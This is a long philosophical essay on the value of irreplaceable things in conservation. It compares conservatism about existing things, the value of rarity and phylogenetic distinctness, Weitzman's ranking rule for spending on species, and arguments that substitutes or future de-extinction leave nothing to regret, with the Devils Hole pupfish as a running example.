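Existential conservatism also protects too much. A sandcastle may have final value, but nobody has reason to make it last for ever. A pleasant sensation has final value too, but it would be silly to keep it when a better one was available. In other cases the view protects the wrong thing. Nebel imagines that someone finds a fake of the lost second book of Aristotle's *Poetics*, written by the medieval philosopher Averroes, and could exchange it for the original. Existential conservatism favours the fake because it is the one that exists.

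Scheffler himself holds that people have reason to preserve the valuable things they themselves value, a view Nebel calls attitudinal conservatism. On his account, valuing something involves being attached to it, and people can only be attached to things they are acquainted with. This explains the bias towards existing things, since nobody is acquainted with a replacement that doesn't exist yet. The view also fits the other cases fairly well. People value a sandcastle partly because the tide will take it, they aren't attached to individual sensations, and they can stay attached to something for a while after losing it.

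But attitudinal conservatism leaves out many things that people may have reason to preserve. Nebel doesn't value opera or Slavic literature, yet he thinks he has some reason to prevent their destruction. The reason could be that losing them may harm people who do value them. But such harm can't be why people should protect an ecosystem that nobody appreciates, or a wilderness that no human has ever touched. Nebel thinks people should preserve such places even if destroying them would make room for more beautiful ones.

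If people can be attached to their memories of something that no longer exists, they could presumably be attached to their idea of something that has never existed. It is then unclear why they should restore the old thing instead of creating the new one.

Nebel's alternative is object-affecting conservatism. On the picture he rejects, goodness is like mass: if you swap one 3-gram object for another, no mass is lost. He thinks goodness is often good *for* someone or something, and that what is good for one person can't make up another person's loss. His argument has three steps:

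1. Some things have status-value, meaning that they are worth caring about for their own sake. If something has status-value, people have reason to want things to go well for it.
2. Continuing to exist is often good for such a thing, because a longer life or friendship may be better as a whole.
3. Coming into existence is not better for a thing than never existing, because otherwise there would have been nothing for which things were worse.

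Concern for a thing's good is a reason to preserve it, but not a reason to create a replacement. Nebel doesn't need to assign extra value to existing things to reach this conclusion.

The view deals with most of the earlier problems. Lasting forever may not be good for a sandcastle. Pleasure is worth having for the sake of the person who feels it, so nobody needs to protect the pleasure for its own sake. An unknown ecosystem can have status-value, and Nebel says bulldozing such an ecosystem is even worse for it than dumping radioactive waste there.

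Restoring an original that has already been replaced is a harder case for object-affecting conservatism. Nebel says people should swap the fake *Poetics* for the real one because the fake may be less worth caring about. But as Quigley objects, almost any theory would recommend replacing a worse thing with a better one. If the replacement is just as good as the original, it also has status-value, and destroying it would be bad for it. Object-affecting conservatism then seems to favour keeping the replacement, as Cohen's view does.

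The third step is also controversial, and the view requires ecosystems to have a good of their own. O'Neill, Holland and Light doubted that felling a stand of trees matters to the stand. Nebel can accept that, since water is good for a plant whether or not anything matters to the plant. But it is much less clear what makes an ecosystem healthy than what makes a plant healthy, if all of the ecosystem's species can change. Nebel doesn't insist that ecosystems have a good. If only sentient beings do, he says, a bias towards anything else is unjustified unless some other principle supports it.

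### A consequentialist reply

Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, might not need any of these theories. In *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, Sass (2021) sets out their best reply before arguing against it. The pen with which Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation plausibly has extra final value because of that use. If history and rarity add final value in this way, many of the things conservatives want to keep are worth more than their replacements. The meadow "worth 10" may really be worth 13, in which case keeping it rather than the wetland maximises value.

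Defenders of keeping existing things can stipulate that the replacement is more valuable, even counting the value of the original's history. But people asked to imagine this may fail to, and may still be thinking of an old building as more valuable when they say it should stay.

Sass tries to avoid this problem by comparing two choices. In the first, a town can keep its old cathedral or replace it with a theme park. In the second, the same town has no cathedral and can build either one or the theme park. Sass thinks it could be right to keep the cathedral in the first case and build the theme park in the second. In his example, the reason to preserve a cathedral has a weight of 98, the reason to create one 90, and the reason to create the theme park 95. If value corresponds to the strength of reasons to create, the theme park is more valuable than the cathedral, but the town should still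 keep the cathedral if it already has one.

Consequentialists will suspect that the old cathedral seems more worth keeping because it already has a history. Sass therefore adds to the example that the theme park's building permits will take so long that a new cathedral would have the same kind of historical significance by the time the park opened. This doesn't quite make the two cathedrals equal, since the old one would also gain history during the delay.

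Sass explains the difference by arguing that people owe their cultural heritage a certain respect, which they show by looking after what they have inherited, not by producing as many future heirlooms as possible. This also explains why an art lover might cry over a good painting that the artist painted over to make a great one, while an executive who cried over an old office would seem odd.

Sass mostly defends things that connect people with a shared history. This is a plausible defence of cathedrals, but it gives up much of what was distinctive about Cohen's view. It would give little protection to a new statue or to a beetle that has never played any part in human culture.

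### Attachment and contentment

Quigley makes attachment central to the theory. People get used to the things around them and become sensitive to what is good about those things, so losing them hurts. Attachment usually fades slowly after a loss, which explains why people want to restore a building that burnt down last year more than one that burnt down centuries ago. Quigley accepts that attachment can even be a reason to favour something that has never existed. If a friend has spent years designing a dream house, it would be better to give her that house than a slightly superior one that means nothing to her.

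This explains the bias but doesn't show that it is good, and critics suspect it is only status quo bias. Quigley's justification comes from Cohen's idea of accepting the given. Someone always ready to trade in their home or spouse for a better one would probably be miserable, even if every trade succeeded. A moderate tendency to stick with what one has makes for a better life. On this account, conservatism doesn't conflict with maximising value, because the pain of lost attachments and the benefits of contentment are part of the total.

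Quigley suggests that a conservative might treat familiar things as 1.2 times as valuable as they really are. The meadow would then count for 12, the same as the wetland, but only for people who knew it. Quigley accepts this, and doubts that concern for remote ecosystems is part of ordinary conservatism. He points out that most people happily eat factory-farmed pigs, which have a much stronger claim to moral status than trees or planets. But people may be inconsistent, and their behavior doesn't show that a remote ecosystem has no claim on them.

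### Silted ponds and hay meadows

Natural processes constantly replace existing things. Ponds fill with silt, trees shade out meadows, and species arrive and die out. A bias towards whatever exists might seem to require people to prevent all these changes, for example by dredging every pond indefinitely.

Cohen's partial answer, as Bader explains, is that his bias covers future things as well as present ones, provided they will exist whatever anyone decides. If a pond will turn into a marsh regardless, the bias favours the marsh as much as the pond, and conservatives have no special reason to regret the change. But this answer gets weaker as people gain more control over nature. Anyone with a digger can keep a pond open, so whether the marsh ever exists now depends on what people decide. Bader adds that Cohen doesn't say whether people should delay a replacement they can't prevent.

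Nebel could say that a pond, like a sandcastle, has a proper end, and that preserving it past that end isn't good for it. But he suggests that a drawing's proper end may depend on what the artist intended, and a pond has no artist. If silting up is a pond's proper end because it is natural, then natural extinction seems to be a species' proper end too.

Accepting the given suggests a simpler rule of accepting the changes nature brings and resisting the ones people propose. This rule would let the pond silt up but stop a developer from draining it. At Devils Hole, however, managers following it would have accepted the effects of the earthquakes and left the pupfish to survive or die out without help. Particular value favours the rescue, so two of Cohen's own reasons conflict.

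Newly arrived species get surprisingly strong protection under this view. The plants that grew from ballast soil at Reposaari have the same premium as an equally valuable flora that has been there since the ice retreated. Conservatives can still oppose a new species that is driving out ten others, because all ten have premiums too. Removing it from one coast may also leave it thriving elsewhere, so only a local population is lost.

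Existential conservatism also applies to landscapes that people made, but what it favours depends awkwardly on timing. At Yosemite, it favoured the meadows until the burning stopped, and then the brush that replaced them. Managers who wanted to bring the meadows back would have had to show that the meadows were better than the brush by more than the premium. According to Quigley, Cohen accepted that his view favours the replacement in such cases, but regarded this as a shortcoming. Quigley's own theory handles these cases better because he thinks people can become familiar with things that vanished before they were born, so descendants of the Ahwahneechee could still have a special reason to restore the meadows.

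The best reply to the worry about age is that an equal premium doesn't mean equal protection. An ancient forest might be worth 30 and a hay meadow 10, partly because of the forest's history. If each gets a premium of 3, the forest is still much harder to replace. A conservative can therefore agree with Bradford about what makes the forest so valuable, and add that people shouldn't plough up the meadow for a slightly better nature reserve. That seems right, and Elliot would find it harder to defend the meadow this way, because farmers made it.

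But the premium then adds very little to the case for keeping the pupfish. The usual reason for keeping them is their long isolation in the cavern, which is counted in the 30, not the 3. A new fish bred last year and released into an empty pool would get the same 3.

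## The view that rare and distinct life counts for more

Cohen's premium is the same whether a fish has dozens of close relatives or none. Many conservationists would find that odd, because they think it would be worse to lose the last member of an ancient group than one beetle among hundreds much like it. They also put far more effort into protecting pandas than pigeons. A third view of irreplaceability starts from such judgements and holds that living things count for more when they are rare or when little else resembles them.

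### Whether uniqueness adds value

In 1965 the philosopher Monroe Beardsley described a sheet of stamps with part of the picture printed upside down. He thought such stamps were valuable for their own sake, but only because other stamps were the right way up. Shelly Kagan later used rarity to make the same point, that a thing's final value can depend on what else exists. Both thought uniqueness could add to the value of something already good, but neither thought it could make a worthless thing valuable. Bradford calls this view the uniqueness thesis and argues against it.

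She objects that if uniqueness adds value, and people have some reason to promote whatever is good, then they have some reason to make valuable things more unusual. Printing more upside-down stamps would only make them ordinary. But painting a Stradivarius with green and white stripes would make it less like other violins, and so would destroying all the other Stradivariuses. The same argument implies that there is some reason to kill all but one of the last giant pandas. If astronomers found life on a second planet, there would be some reason to destroy it so that Earth would remain the only planet with life.

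Defenders of the thesis don't have to recommend killing the other pandas, since those pandas would be worth far more than the value the survivor gained. But Bradford thinks there isn't even a weak, outweighed reason to kill them. The defenders could reply that uniqueness adds so little value that nobody notices the reason, but then uniqueness can't explain why people care so much about the last of anything. Musicians take Stradivariuses on planes and in taxis, but they would be much more careful if only one were left. Bradford says she would take a bullet for the last one, though perhaps not for the second-to-last.

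Bradford's own solution is to keep rarity out of the sum of value. She thinks that when a thing is good because of its unreinstantiable properties, it becomes more irreplaceable as the number of such things falls. As a rough model, she suggests that the reason to protect each one has a strength of 100 divided by the number left. With 50 violins the figure is 2 for each, with two it is 50, and with one it is 100. A higher figure doesn't make the world better, so nobody has a reason to smash violins to raise it. Bradford doesn't say how to weigh degrees of irreplaceability against amounts of value. She leaves open, for example, whether to save a mediocre Monet or a work of genius by a living artist.

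### The variety of the whole

A simpler reply to the panda objection is that the value belongs to the variety of the whole, not to the rare individual. Suppose the world is better by 100 for having pandas at all, and by a further 1 for each panda. Killing one panda then lowers the total by 1, or by 101 if it is the last. This explains why the last panda matters so much more than the others without giving anyone a reason to kill the others, since every death lowers the total. It also handles the case of the second planet, because destroying the life there would make Earth's more unusual but reduce the variety in the universe.

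A view that gives rare life more weight should still give each panda some weight. J. Baird Callicott wrote that the preciousness of an individual deer is inversely proportional to the size of its population. Taken literally, this means that ten deer are worth as much in total as ten thousand, so a cull that left only ten would not reduce their total value.

James (2024), in *Rarity and Endangerment*, doubts that rarity adds any final value even to a single animal. He imagines a zoo visitor who admires a young Javan rhino called Tukul, then learns how few Javan rhinos are left and starts to think of him as precious. James suspects that learning this only draws her attention to value Tukul already had. But he thinks rare animals often have extra value as a means. For example, a fertile rhino might help save its species by breeding. James calls this progenitive value, and it usually rises steeply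 as numbers fall.

Progenitive value doesn't always rise as a species becomes rarer. If there are 99 males and one female, her death makes the males rarer, but they can no longer save the species by breeding. The northern white rhinoceros whose eggs were used to make the embryos has progenitive value even though she can't carry a calf. The last member of a species usually has no progenitive value, but it has what James calls persistence value, because the species exists for as long as that animal does.

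Progenitive value probably explains most of what people feel about the last few pandas. But it is only as important as the survival of the species, so it can't show that species are worth saving.

Rare and distinct species might count for more because they add to diversity. Lilly-Marlene Russow objected in 1981 that if diversity were good in itself, people ought to create new species wherever possible, even bizarre ones with no purpose except to be different. Kawall, in *Environmental Diversity and the Value of the Unusual*, replies that other values can outweigh this one. Someone who saves a child rather than a painting from a burning house can still value beauty for its own sake. Likewise, someone who values diversity can decline to create a new species because it might suffer, have nowhere to live, or cost money that would do more good elsewhere.

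Bradford rejected much the same reply from her opponents about the pandas, but Kawall's conclusion is easier to accept. It seems absurd that there is even a very weak reason to kill pandas, whereas a harmless new fish in an empty pond might well make the world slightly better. The more serious worry is that if variety is all that matters, the new fish could also make up for an old one that died out.

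Kawall also distinguishes being unusual from being rare. An ant subspecies with only a few colonies might differ from other ants just in having slightly longer legs. Elephants would be more unusual than these ants even if there were millions of elephants, because few animals are that big or have trunks. Similarly, Philip Glass's music stays unusual however many recordings of it people buy. Valuing unusualness has an advantage over valuing rarity, because it gives people a reason to protect elephants before they become endangered.

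### Whether species matter as such

*Appreciating the Forest from the Trees* (2023), on the Blog of the APA (the American Philosophical Association), points out that a species arguably isn't sentient, rational, or even alive. On most moral theories, it is therefore hard to see how a species could have final value. Russow concluded that species don't matter in themselves. She thought people value individual animals and plants, mostly for aesthetic reasons, and want species to survive so that there will be more of these individuals.

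Russow's test cases, as listed in course slides from Manchester University, include Père David's deer, malarial mosquitoes, and the Appaloosa horse, which is a breed and not a species. The hardest for her was the snail darter, a small fish that delayed a dam in Tennessee in the 1970s. Her idea of aesthetic value was broad enough to include a drab plant that is marvellously adapted to its surroundings. She still thought the darter might have none, and that people might then have to accept that it wasn't worth preserving.

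Kawall thinks she used the word "aesthetic" too broadly and still left out the snail darter. He would protect the fish for being unusual, since he believed it lived in only one body of water. But people later found snail darters in other rivers, and in 2025 a team of biologists argued that the fish was never a separate species, just an eastern population of another darter.

Elliott Sober also relied on aesthetic value, because he wanted to defend environmentalism without giving up familiar moral theories. According to a summary by Oxford University Press, he rejected the arguments that any species might turn out to be useful and that each extinction brings disaster closer. He also rejected the idea that wild things are better than domesticated ones. Sober had called the usefulness argument an argument from ignorance. Attfield (2011), in *Sober, Environmentalists, Species, and Ignorance*,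 thinks Sober was unfair to it and calls it an argument from probability. People may know nothing about a particular plant and still have good grounds to expect that a few in every thousand will be useful.

An aesthetic account fits the idea that distinct species count for more. A gallery with forty similar seascapes loses less by selling one than by selling its only portrait. But the account is a weak defence of species that nobody finds interesting to look at, including a large share of the world's beetles and worms.

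Holmes Rolston thinks Russow and Sober looked for value in the wrong place. In *Duties to Endangered Species* (1995), he argues that a species is a living lineage, and that each organism inherits its way of life from the lineage and passes it on. When one *Rhododendron chapmanii* dies, another grows in its place, and the species needs this turnover to adapt, but when the last one dies, a lineage many thousands of years old ends and can't start again. Rolston calls causing such an extinction "superkilling", because it kills the kind as well as the individual. He thinks people have a duty not to do it, though the duty can be overridden, for example in the case of pests and diseases.

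Rolston doesn't think rarity is valuable in itself. He notes that people are glad some diseases are rare. A naturally rare plant may be unimportant to its ecosystem. He respects a rare flower for having solved the problem of living where it does, which a common flower has also done.

His argument has a gap, though, because he calls the individual a token and the species a type, but also calls a species a historical individual whose name works like a proper name. If a species is a type, new tokens could in principle bring it back. Only a lineage is lost for good, so superkilling describes the loss of a lineage much better than the loss of a type.

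Rolston's view values lineages, but it doesn't make distinct species count for more. The tidal shore beggar's-tick is an endangered weed that closely resembles its common relatives. If extinction is wrong because it ends a lineage, then ending this one counts as what Rolston calls superkilling just as much as ending a lineage with no living relatives. Rolston allows that duties to species vary in strength, but he ties this to how highly developed the species are. Explaining why an isolated lineage might matter more requires a way to measure how much of the tree of life disappears with it.

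### Measuring distinctness

In 1992 the biologist Daniel Faith proposed measuring the diversity of a group of species by the total length of the branches that connect them on the evolutionary tree, a measure called phylogenetic diversity. Branch length usually represents time, on the assumption that species that separated long ago have had longer to become different.

Suppose a family has three species, A, B and C. A and B share a branch of 8 million years, and then each has 2 million years of its own. C has 10 million years of its own. The branches since the common ancestor of all three add up to 8 + 2 + 2 + 10, or 22 million years.

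If C dies out, the family loses 10 million years of evolutionary history. If A dies out and B survives, it loses only 2 million, because the 8 million years that A and B share survive in B. But if B has an even chance of dying out as well, the expected loss from A's extinction is 6 million years, made up of A's own 2 million and half of the shared 8 million. If both A and B die out, the family loses 12 million years, which is more than it would lose with C. Officials who let A die out because B is so similar may be making a mistake if B is also at risk.

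Phylogenetic diversity also avoids the panda objection. If B goes extinct, A becomes much more distinct, with 10 million years of its own instead of 2 million. But the total falls from 22 million years to 20 million, so nobody who wants to keep the total high has a reason to drive B extinct.

Rao's index, which ecologists often use, lacks this advantage. It is the average difference between two individuals picked at random. If A, B and C are equally common, and the difference between two species is the length of the branches separating them, the index is about 9.8. If B dies out, the index rises to 10, because B was so similar to A. Anyone maximising the index would therefore have a reason to exterminate B. Mulier, Courtois and Figuieres (2015) compared Rao's index with one by the economist Martin Weitzman in an ecosystem of three species, and found that maximising each index sometimes meant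 protecting different species.

Measuring branches also makes it less important where taxonomists draw the line between species. Rolston mentions that botanists disagree about whether two rare mallows, one in Illinois and one in Virginia, are separate species. The branch between them is the same length either way, but if people counted species instead, that classification would decide whether losing the Illinois plants mattered a great deal or hardly at all.

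The best-known scores of this kind come from the Zoological Society of London, which launched a programme in 2007 for species that are evolutionarily distinct and globally endangered (EDGE). The original score divided each branch equally among the living species that descend from it. A and B therefore get 6 each (their own 2 plus half of the shared 8), and C gets 10. The score also rises with the risk of extinction. Each step up the Red List, the standard international list of threatened species, counts for about as much as doubling a species' distinctness. If A were critically endangered and C were safe, A would rank first by a wide margin.

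Under the original score, A got the same credit for the shared branch whether B was thriving or nearly extinct. A 2023 revision fixed this by taking into account relatives' chances of extinction. A's distinctness is now close to 2 if B is safe, 6 if B has an even chance of dying out, and close to 10 if B is almost certain to die out.

Weitzman (1993) had made a similar point about real birds in *What to Preserve?*, which compared all fifteen species of crane using differences in their DNA and experts' guesses about which would die out in the wild within 50 years. The whooping crane was one of the two most endangered, with a 35% chance of extinction. It was also among the most famous, and had recovered from 16 wild birds in 1941 to about 150. But its DNA was only 29 units from that of the Eurasian crane, which was in little danger.

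The black crowned crane of central Africa had a 19% chance of extinction. Its nearest relative, the grey crowned crane, was 86 units away, and every other crane was at least 336 units away. Losing the black crowned crane would therefore be about three times as great a loss as losing the whooping crane, and far greater if the grey crowned crane died out too. On these figures, the grey crowned crane also deserves attention. It had only a 6% chance of extinction, but it was the best insurance against losing the crowned cranes as a group.

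### Irreplaceable places

Conservation planners use "irreplaceability" in a narrower sense. Since the 1990s they have scored sites by how likely each is to be needed to meet a set of targets.

For example, suppose planners want to protect an orchid and a frog but can afford only two of four sites. The orchid grows only at the first site, the frog lives at the second and third, and the fourth has neither species. Only two pairs include both species, the first site with the second and the first with the third. The first site is in both pairs, so its irreplaceability is 100%. The second and third sites score 50% each, and the fourth scores zero. If a developer then drains the third site, the second site's score rises from 50% to 100%, though the site itself has not changed.

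This is close to Martin's idea that irreplaceability depends on the alternatives available at the time. The score also depends on the targets, which people choose. If the planners decided that one orchid was as good as another, the first site might score much lower. A dull meadow can score 100% because it has the only population of a target species. So the score is useful for deciding what to buy first, but it doesn't show that anything at the site is valuable.

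### Weitzman's ark

Distinctness alone doesn't tell anyone how to spend money. Weitzman (1998), in *The Noah's Ark Problem*, imagined Noah with too little room for every species and looked for a rule to rank them. His answer was:

Priority = (distinctiveness + utility) × gain in survival probability ÷ cost

Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman's Noah's Ark Problem* (2019) explains that utility covers whatever people value about a species apart from its distinctiveness, such as the cuteness of pandas and the usefulness of goats. The gain in survival probability and the cost are those of the project being considered. Weitzman showed that the rule is approximately optimal for a budget of any size.

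The less distinct species can easily take priority. Suppose two projects each cost $1 million. One would raise C's chance of survival by 10 percentage points, and the other would raise the chance for A, the less distinct species, by 30.

| | Distinctiveness | Utility | Gain in survival probability | Cost ($ million) | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 10 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| A, if B is safe | 2 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 |
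| A, if B has an even chance | 6 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.8 |
| A, if B is safe but people are fond of A | 2 | 4 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.8 |

C comes first if B is safe and nobody cares about A for any other reason. But A comes first if B is in danger, or if people like A enough. A would also come first if B were safe and A's project cost half as much, since A's priority would then be 1.2.

The rule rightly implies that the most irreplaceable species should not always get the money. Spending on C achieves very little if C is almost certain to survive anyway, or almost certain to die out whatever anyone does.

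Adding distinctiveness to utility is harder to justify, because it requires deciding how many million years of evolution are worth as much as people's fondness for pandas. That weighting can't be derived from biology, and a different one could reverse the ranking. Weitzman and the economist Andrew Metrick also studied what American governments spent on endangered species. Harvard Magazine (1999) reported their finding that the loss of diversity did not seem to drive the choices, and that the money went to large, appealing animals such as the bald eagle and the grey wolf. This spending could still be rational under Weitzman's rule, which counts people's liking for eagles as utility, but it suggests that distinctiveness gets very little weight in practice.

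### What the numbers leave out

These measures assign each species an amount of evolutionary history, so saving some species can offset the loss of another. Ten minor beetle species with 1 million years of unshared history each add up to as much as C. If a project saved all ten but lost C, the total would be unchanged. Defenders of irreplaceable value would say that something is still lost, as it is when better art replaces the Sistine Chapel. Phylogenetic diversity can explain why losing C is a bigger loss than losing A, but not why anyone should still regret losing C after other gains have restored the total.

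How hard distinctness is to replace also depends on the units used to measure it. Nobody can make a 10-million-year branch in less than 10 million years, so distinctness measured in time is very hard to replace. But Weitzman based his distances between cranes on their DNA. An engineer who could write enough differences into a genome could produce a bird as distinct, by that measure, as any crane.

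Distantly related species can also look alike. McGinn, in *The Value of a Life*, imagines two distantly related bird species that evolve until nobody can tell them apart, and thinks losing one of them would be less bad than losing a species unlike any other. Phylogenetic diversity still counts the full length of each bird's separate branch. McGinn is right if people value species for what they are like, but on the historical view the two birds are different achievements that look the same. Weitzman used genetic distances mainly because scientists had measured them, and admitted that the link between genes and physical or behavioural differences was controversial.

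The ranking rule also treats species separately, although one may depend on another. If species A eats only species C, a project that saves A but lets C die out will fail. Mulier and colleagues therefore added interactions between species to both indices they compared. Rolston would go further, because he thinks a species is what it is only in its habitat, and that a zoo locks up a collection of individuals and cuts the species off from the place that shaped it. A score based on branches is the same for wild and captive cranes, unless someone decides in advance to count only wild birds, as Weitzman did.

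James suggests that one bad thing about an animal's death is that its way of experiencing the world disappears, and that this is less bad if similar animals survive. The death of the last Javan rhino would then be worse than the death of one among many, and the death of the last rhino of any kind would be worse still. As with the evolutionary tree, a loss is worse when no close relatives remain. But this view would rank species differently, because branch lengths don't measure what it is like to be an animal, and a plant might have a very long branch and no experiences.

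The Devils Hole pupfish scores low on most of these measures. Geneticists' estimates of how long it has been isolated range from under a thousand years to about 60,000, and it has close relatives in nearby springs. Even 60,000 years is only 0.06 on the scale where C scores 10. Under Weitzman's rule, its utility to people would have to be very high to justify the cost of its tank, although a rescue could greatly improve its chances of survival because its risk of extinction is high. Yet Devils Hole itself scores 100% for irreplaceability in any plan to protect the fish in its natural habitat.

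## The view that a good enough substitute leaves nothing to regret

Elliot and Cohen would both have found something to regret if the wild pupfish had died out and tank fish had replaced them. People who accept substitutes would ask only how good the tank fish were. The same question arises for more ordinary things. The Victorian poet Gerard Manley Hopkins wrote a poem lamenting the felling of a row of poplars near Oxford, but people have since replanted them twice. A defender of substitution would say that walkers lost only some years of shade. In *Preserving value in the face of climate change*, Westeren (2025) considers whether Hopkins was shortsighted about people's power to repair the damage they do, but goes on to defend irreplaceable value.

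### Welfarism

The simplest argument for this view comes from welfarism, which holds that only the welfare of beings that can feel matters for its own sake. The lawyer William Baxter held a narrow form of it in 1974, writing that penguins are important because people enjoy seeing them walk about on rocks. Most welfarist philosophers would count the penguins' enjoyment as well. But a species or a forest can't enjoy anything, so if a substitute leaves every person and animal at least as well off, a welfarist has nothing to regret.

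This doesn't make individual animals replaceable in the way that poplars are. Killing a wild pupfish may be bad for that fish, even if many tank fish could replace it. But a species can die out without harm to any of its members, if the last ones live out their natural span and leave no young. Some welfarists think that most wild animals suffer more than they enjoy. If they are right, a gap in a species' history might be an improvement.

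Other welfarists are keen conservationists. Peter Singer, who counts the interests of all sentient animals, argues in *Practical Ethics* that another forest may grow after people cut down an ancient one, but it won't have the same continuity with the past. He expects future generations to care about wilderness, so he counts its destruction as a loss to them. A welfarist can therefore hold that a substitute leaves nothing to regret only if people don't mind having the substitute.

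### Krieger's plastic trees

In 1972, officials in Los Angeles County put artificial trees along a strip of roadside where the soil above a new culvert was only 11 to 18 inches deep, too shallow for real ones. The trees had factory-made leaves wired to plumbing pipes and were set in epoxy-coated rock. Vandals tore some of them down and the planting stopped, according to a chapter published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

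A year later, Martin Krieger published an article in *Science* called "What's Wrong with Plastic Trees?" He guessed that very little was wrong with them. Krieger thought that people learn to want rare environments, partly from advertising, and that public policy could influence what they learn. Instead of paying more and more to protect a few scarce places, a society could teach people to enjoy places it can easily supply. He mentioned artificial prairies, photographs, recordings and models, and even direct manipulation of the brain. He was also concerned about who benefits from the environment, since a remote wilderness does most for those who can afford the trip. But he allowed that people may not want to trade some things at all.

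People probably learn to want wilderness, but they also learn to enjoy Shakespeare, and nobody concludes that schools might as well teach children to enjoy the cheapest books instead. The comparison with advertising also proves too much, because if it is acceptable to adjust people's wants until they are content with what is left, almost any loss can be made harmless. John, the hiker in Elliot's example, is content in his plastic forest because he thinks it is real, but he still hasn't got what he wanted. Westeren asks whether it matters that future people value a depleted environment only because earlier generations forced them to get used to it. A welfarist who measures welfare by how far people's preferences are satisfied will find it hard to explain why it matters.

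### What one generation owes the next

The Nobel-winning economist Robert Solow defended substitution without wanting to change anyone's tastes. In *An almost practical step toward sustainability* (1992), he wrote that a sustainable path gives every generation the option of being as well off as the ones before it. On this view, people owe the future a general capacity to live well, which depends on machines, knowledge and skills as well as on minerals and forests. Most natural resources, he said, are "desirable for what they do, not for what they are", so one generation may use them up if it leaves something equally productive in their place.

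Suppose a country extracts 100 million barrels of oil. Each barrel costs $20 to extract and is worth $60 to its users, so the country has used up $40 of natural wealth per barrel, or $4 billion in all. If it invests at least $4 billion in other capital, such as factories and schools, its total capital hasn't fallen. Economists call this Hartwick's rule, after John Hartwick.

The rule depends on some large assumptions. People must be able to substitute other things for natural resources on reasonable terms, even if doing so gets more expensive as the resources run down. Otherwise, Solow said, the economy is like a watch that can be wound only once. Prices must also reflect how scarce things are, and he admitted that the assumption behind this was embarrassing.

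Market prices are little help in valuing the Devils Hole pupfish, which produces almost nothing that anyone buys. Judged by prices alone, a trivial investment would seem to make up for losing it. Solow's partial answer was that it makes perfectly good sense to preserve certain unique and irreplaceable assets for their own sake, such as Yosemite and the Lincoln Memorial. But he insisted that these were rare exceptions, because it is neither possible nor desirable to leave the world exactly as one found it.

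Solow gave no test for what counts as an exception. Uniqueness alone can't be the test, because every species is unique in some way and there are millions of them. Since he allows exceptions, he and the conservationists agree that some things are irreplaceable but disagree about how many.

### No net loss and critical natural capital

Some governments apply a similar rule within nature. A developer may destroy a habitat if gains elsewhere make up for it, so that there is "no net loss". In a simplified scheme, an old meadow might score 12 units per hectare and a new one 6. The developer could then replace two hectares of old meadow with four of new, since both total 24 units.

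John O'Neill, who with Holland wanted conservationists to continue the story of a place, criticised this approach in *What Is Lost through No Net Loss* (2020). One of his objections is that a good life has several parts, and more of one doesn't make up for a lack of another. A bigger house, for example, doesn't compensate someone for having no friends. He also objects that people care about particular places with their own histories. Those who fight to save a local wood are rarely worried about the total amount of woodland in the county.

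The first objection shows that factories can't replace everything forests provide, but a new meadow may provide much the same things as an old one. The second is more serious for the developer, but it is strongest while there are people who know the wood, since their great-grandchildren may be just as fond of whatever grew up in its place.

England's planning rules make exceptions rather like Solow's. Since 2024, many developers have had to increase biodiversity by at least 10%, as measured by an official score, but the government lists some habitats as irreplaceable and treats them separately. These include ancient woodland, blanket bog and coastal sand dunes, the habitat in Elliot's example.

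Ecological economists think that Solow underestimated how much people depend on nature. Herman Daly points out that a fishing fleet is a worthless bequest if there are no fish left (Daly, Jacobs and Skolimowski, 1995). He defends strong sustainability, the view that at least some natural capital has no substitute. *A framework for the practical application* (Ekins, Simon and colleagues, 2003) offers a method for identifying the "critical" natural capital that people have to maintain.

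DesRoches (2019), in *Some Truths Don't Matter*, examines four arguments for strong sustainability and rejects three of them. The first is that people can't make machines without natural materials. This is true, but better techniques might require very little material. The second, Daly's own, is that materials and tools are complements, since a sculptor needs both bronze and tools to shape it. DesRoches replies that this may not be true of all production, and that better designs may overcome a shortage. The third is that nobody would have bothered to make machines if nature could already do everything they do, but the same thing can be a substitute in one setting and a complement in another.

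DesRoches accepts a version of the fourth argument. Some conditions, such as a supply of oxygen, are essential to people in the sense that people would soon cease to exist if those conditions disappeared and everything else stayed the same. So strong sustainability is probably true, but DesRoches thinks it makes little difference to policy, because Solow's followers would also oppose depriving people of oxygen, which would leave them worse off than their predecessors.

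This gives no reason to protect the pupfish, since people would survive without it, as they would without almost any other single species. DesRoches also treats critical natural capital as relative to a time, a place and a level of technology, much as Martin did with irreplaceability, so the list could shrink as people learn to make more things.

*On the Concept and Conservation of Critical Natural Capital* (DesRoches 2020) quotes a broader definition from English Nature, then a government conservation agency. It covers highly valued things that are irreplaceable "for all practical purposes", for instance because of their antiquity, complexity or location. Devils Hole would probably qualify. But this definition assumes that being old or complex can make something irreplaceable, which a defender of substitution denies.

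### The argument from a mature civilisation

If a technologically mature civilisation is on its way, able to do nearly anything that physics allows, the list of things without substitutes might shrink almost to nothing. The argument runs:

1. What makes a species or ecosystem valuable lies in features that something new could have.
2. The information needed to reproduce those features survives or can be recovered.
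3. A technologically mature civilisation could use it to rebuild the thing, or make something better, at little cost.
4. So extinction costs only the delay.

Hardly anyone seems to defend all of this view in print, though several writers have defended parts of it. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) applied similar reasoning to medicine. Drexler thought that patients whose hearts had stopped could be frozen until doctors had molecular machines able to repair every cell. The freezing had to preserve the cells' structure but didn't have to keep them working. He compared relying on future technology to saving for college fees before a child is a student, since people have seen other technologies mature just as parents have seen other children grow up. Nobody has built his repair machines in the forty years since. He was also writing about human patients, who usually want to wake up,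 and a species has no such desire.

The physicist Gregory Benford came closer to applying the argument to wildlife. In *Salvaging the library of life* (1993), he compared the tropical forests to the library of Alexandria on fire, with a mob keeping the fire crews out. Rescuers would have no time to pick out the important books, so they would do best to grab some from every section. He proposed that teams collect everything living on 100 trees in every 100 square kilometres of rainforest, without stopping to identify it, and store it all in liquid nitrogen. He put the cost at $1,000 a tree, including a century of storage, or $1 billion for a million square kilometres. Later generations with much better biology could study the samples and perhaps resurrect the species.

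Stewart Brand, who helped to start a project to revive the passenger pigeon, said in *Reviving Extinct Species* (2013) that synthetic biology was about to "liberate conservation in a spectacular way". Eco Resilience Initiative's *BioBanking* predicts that people will be able to re-create species from frozen tissue "almost certainly within the next 200 years".

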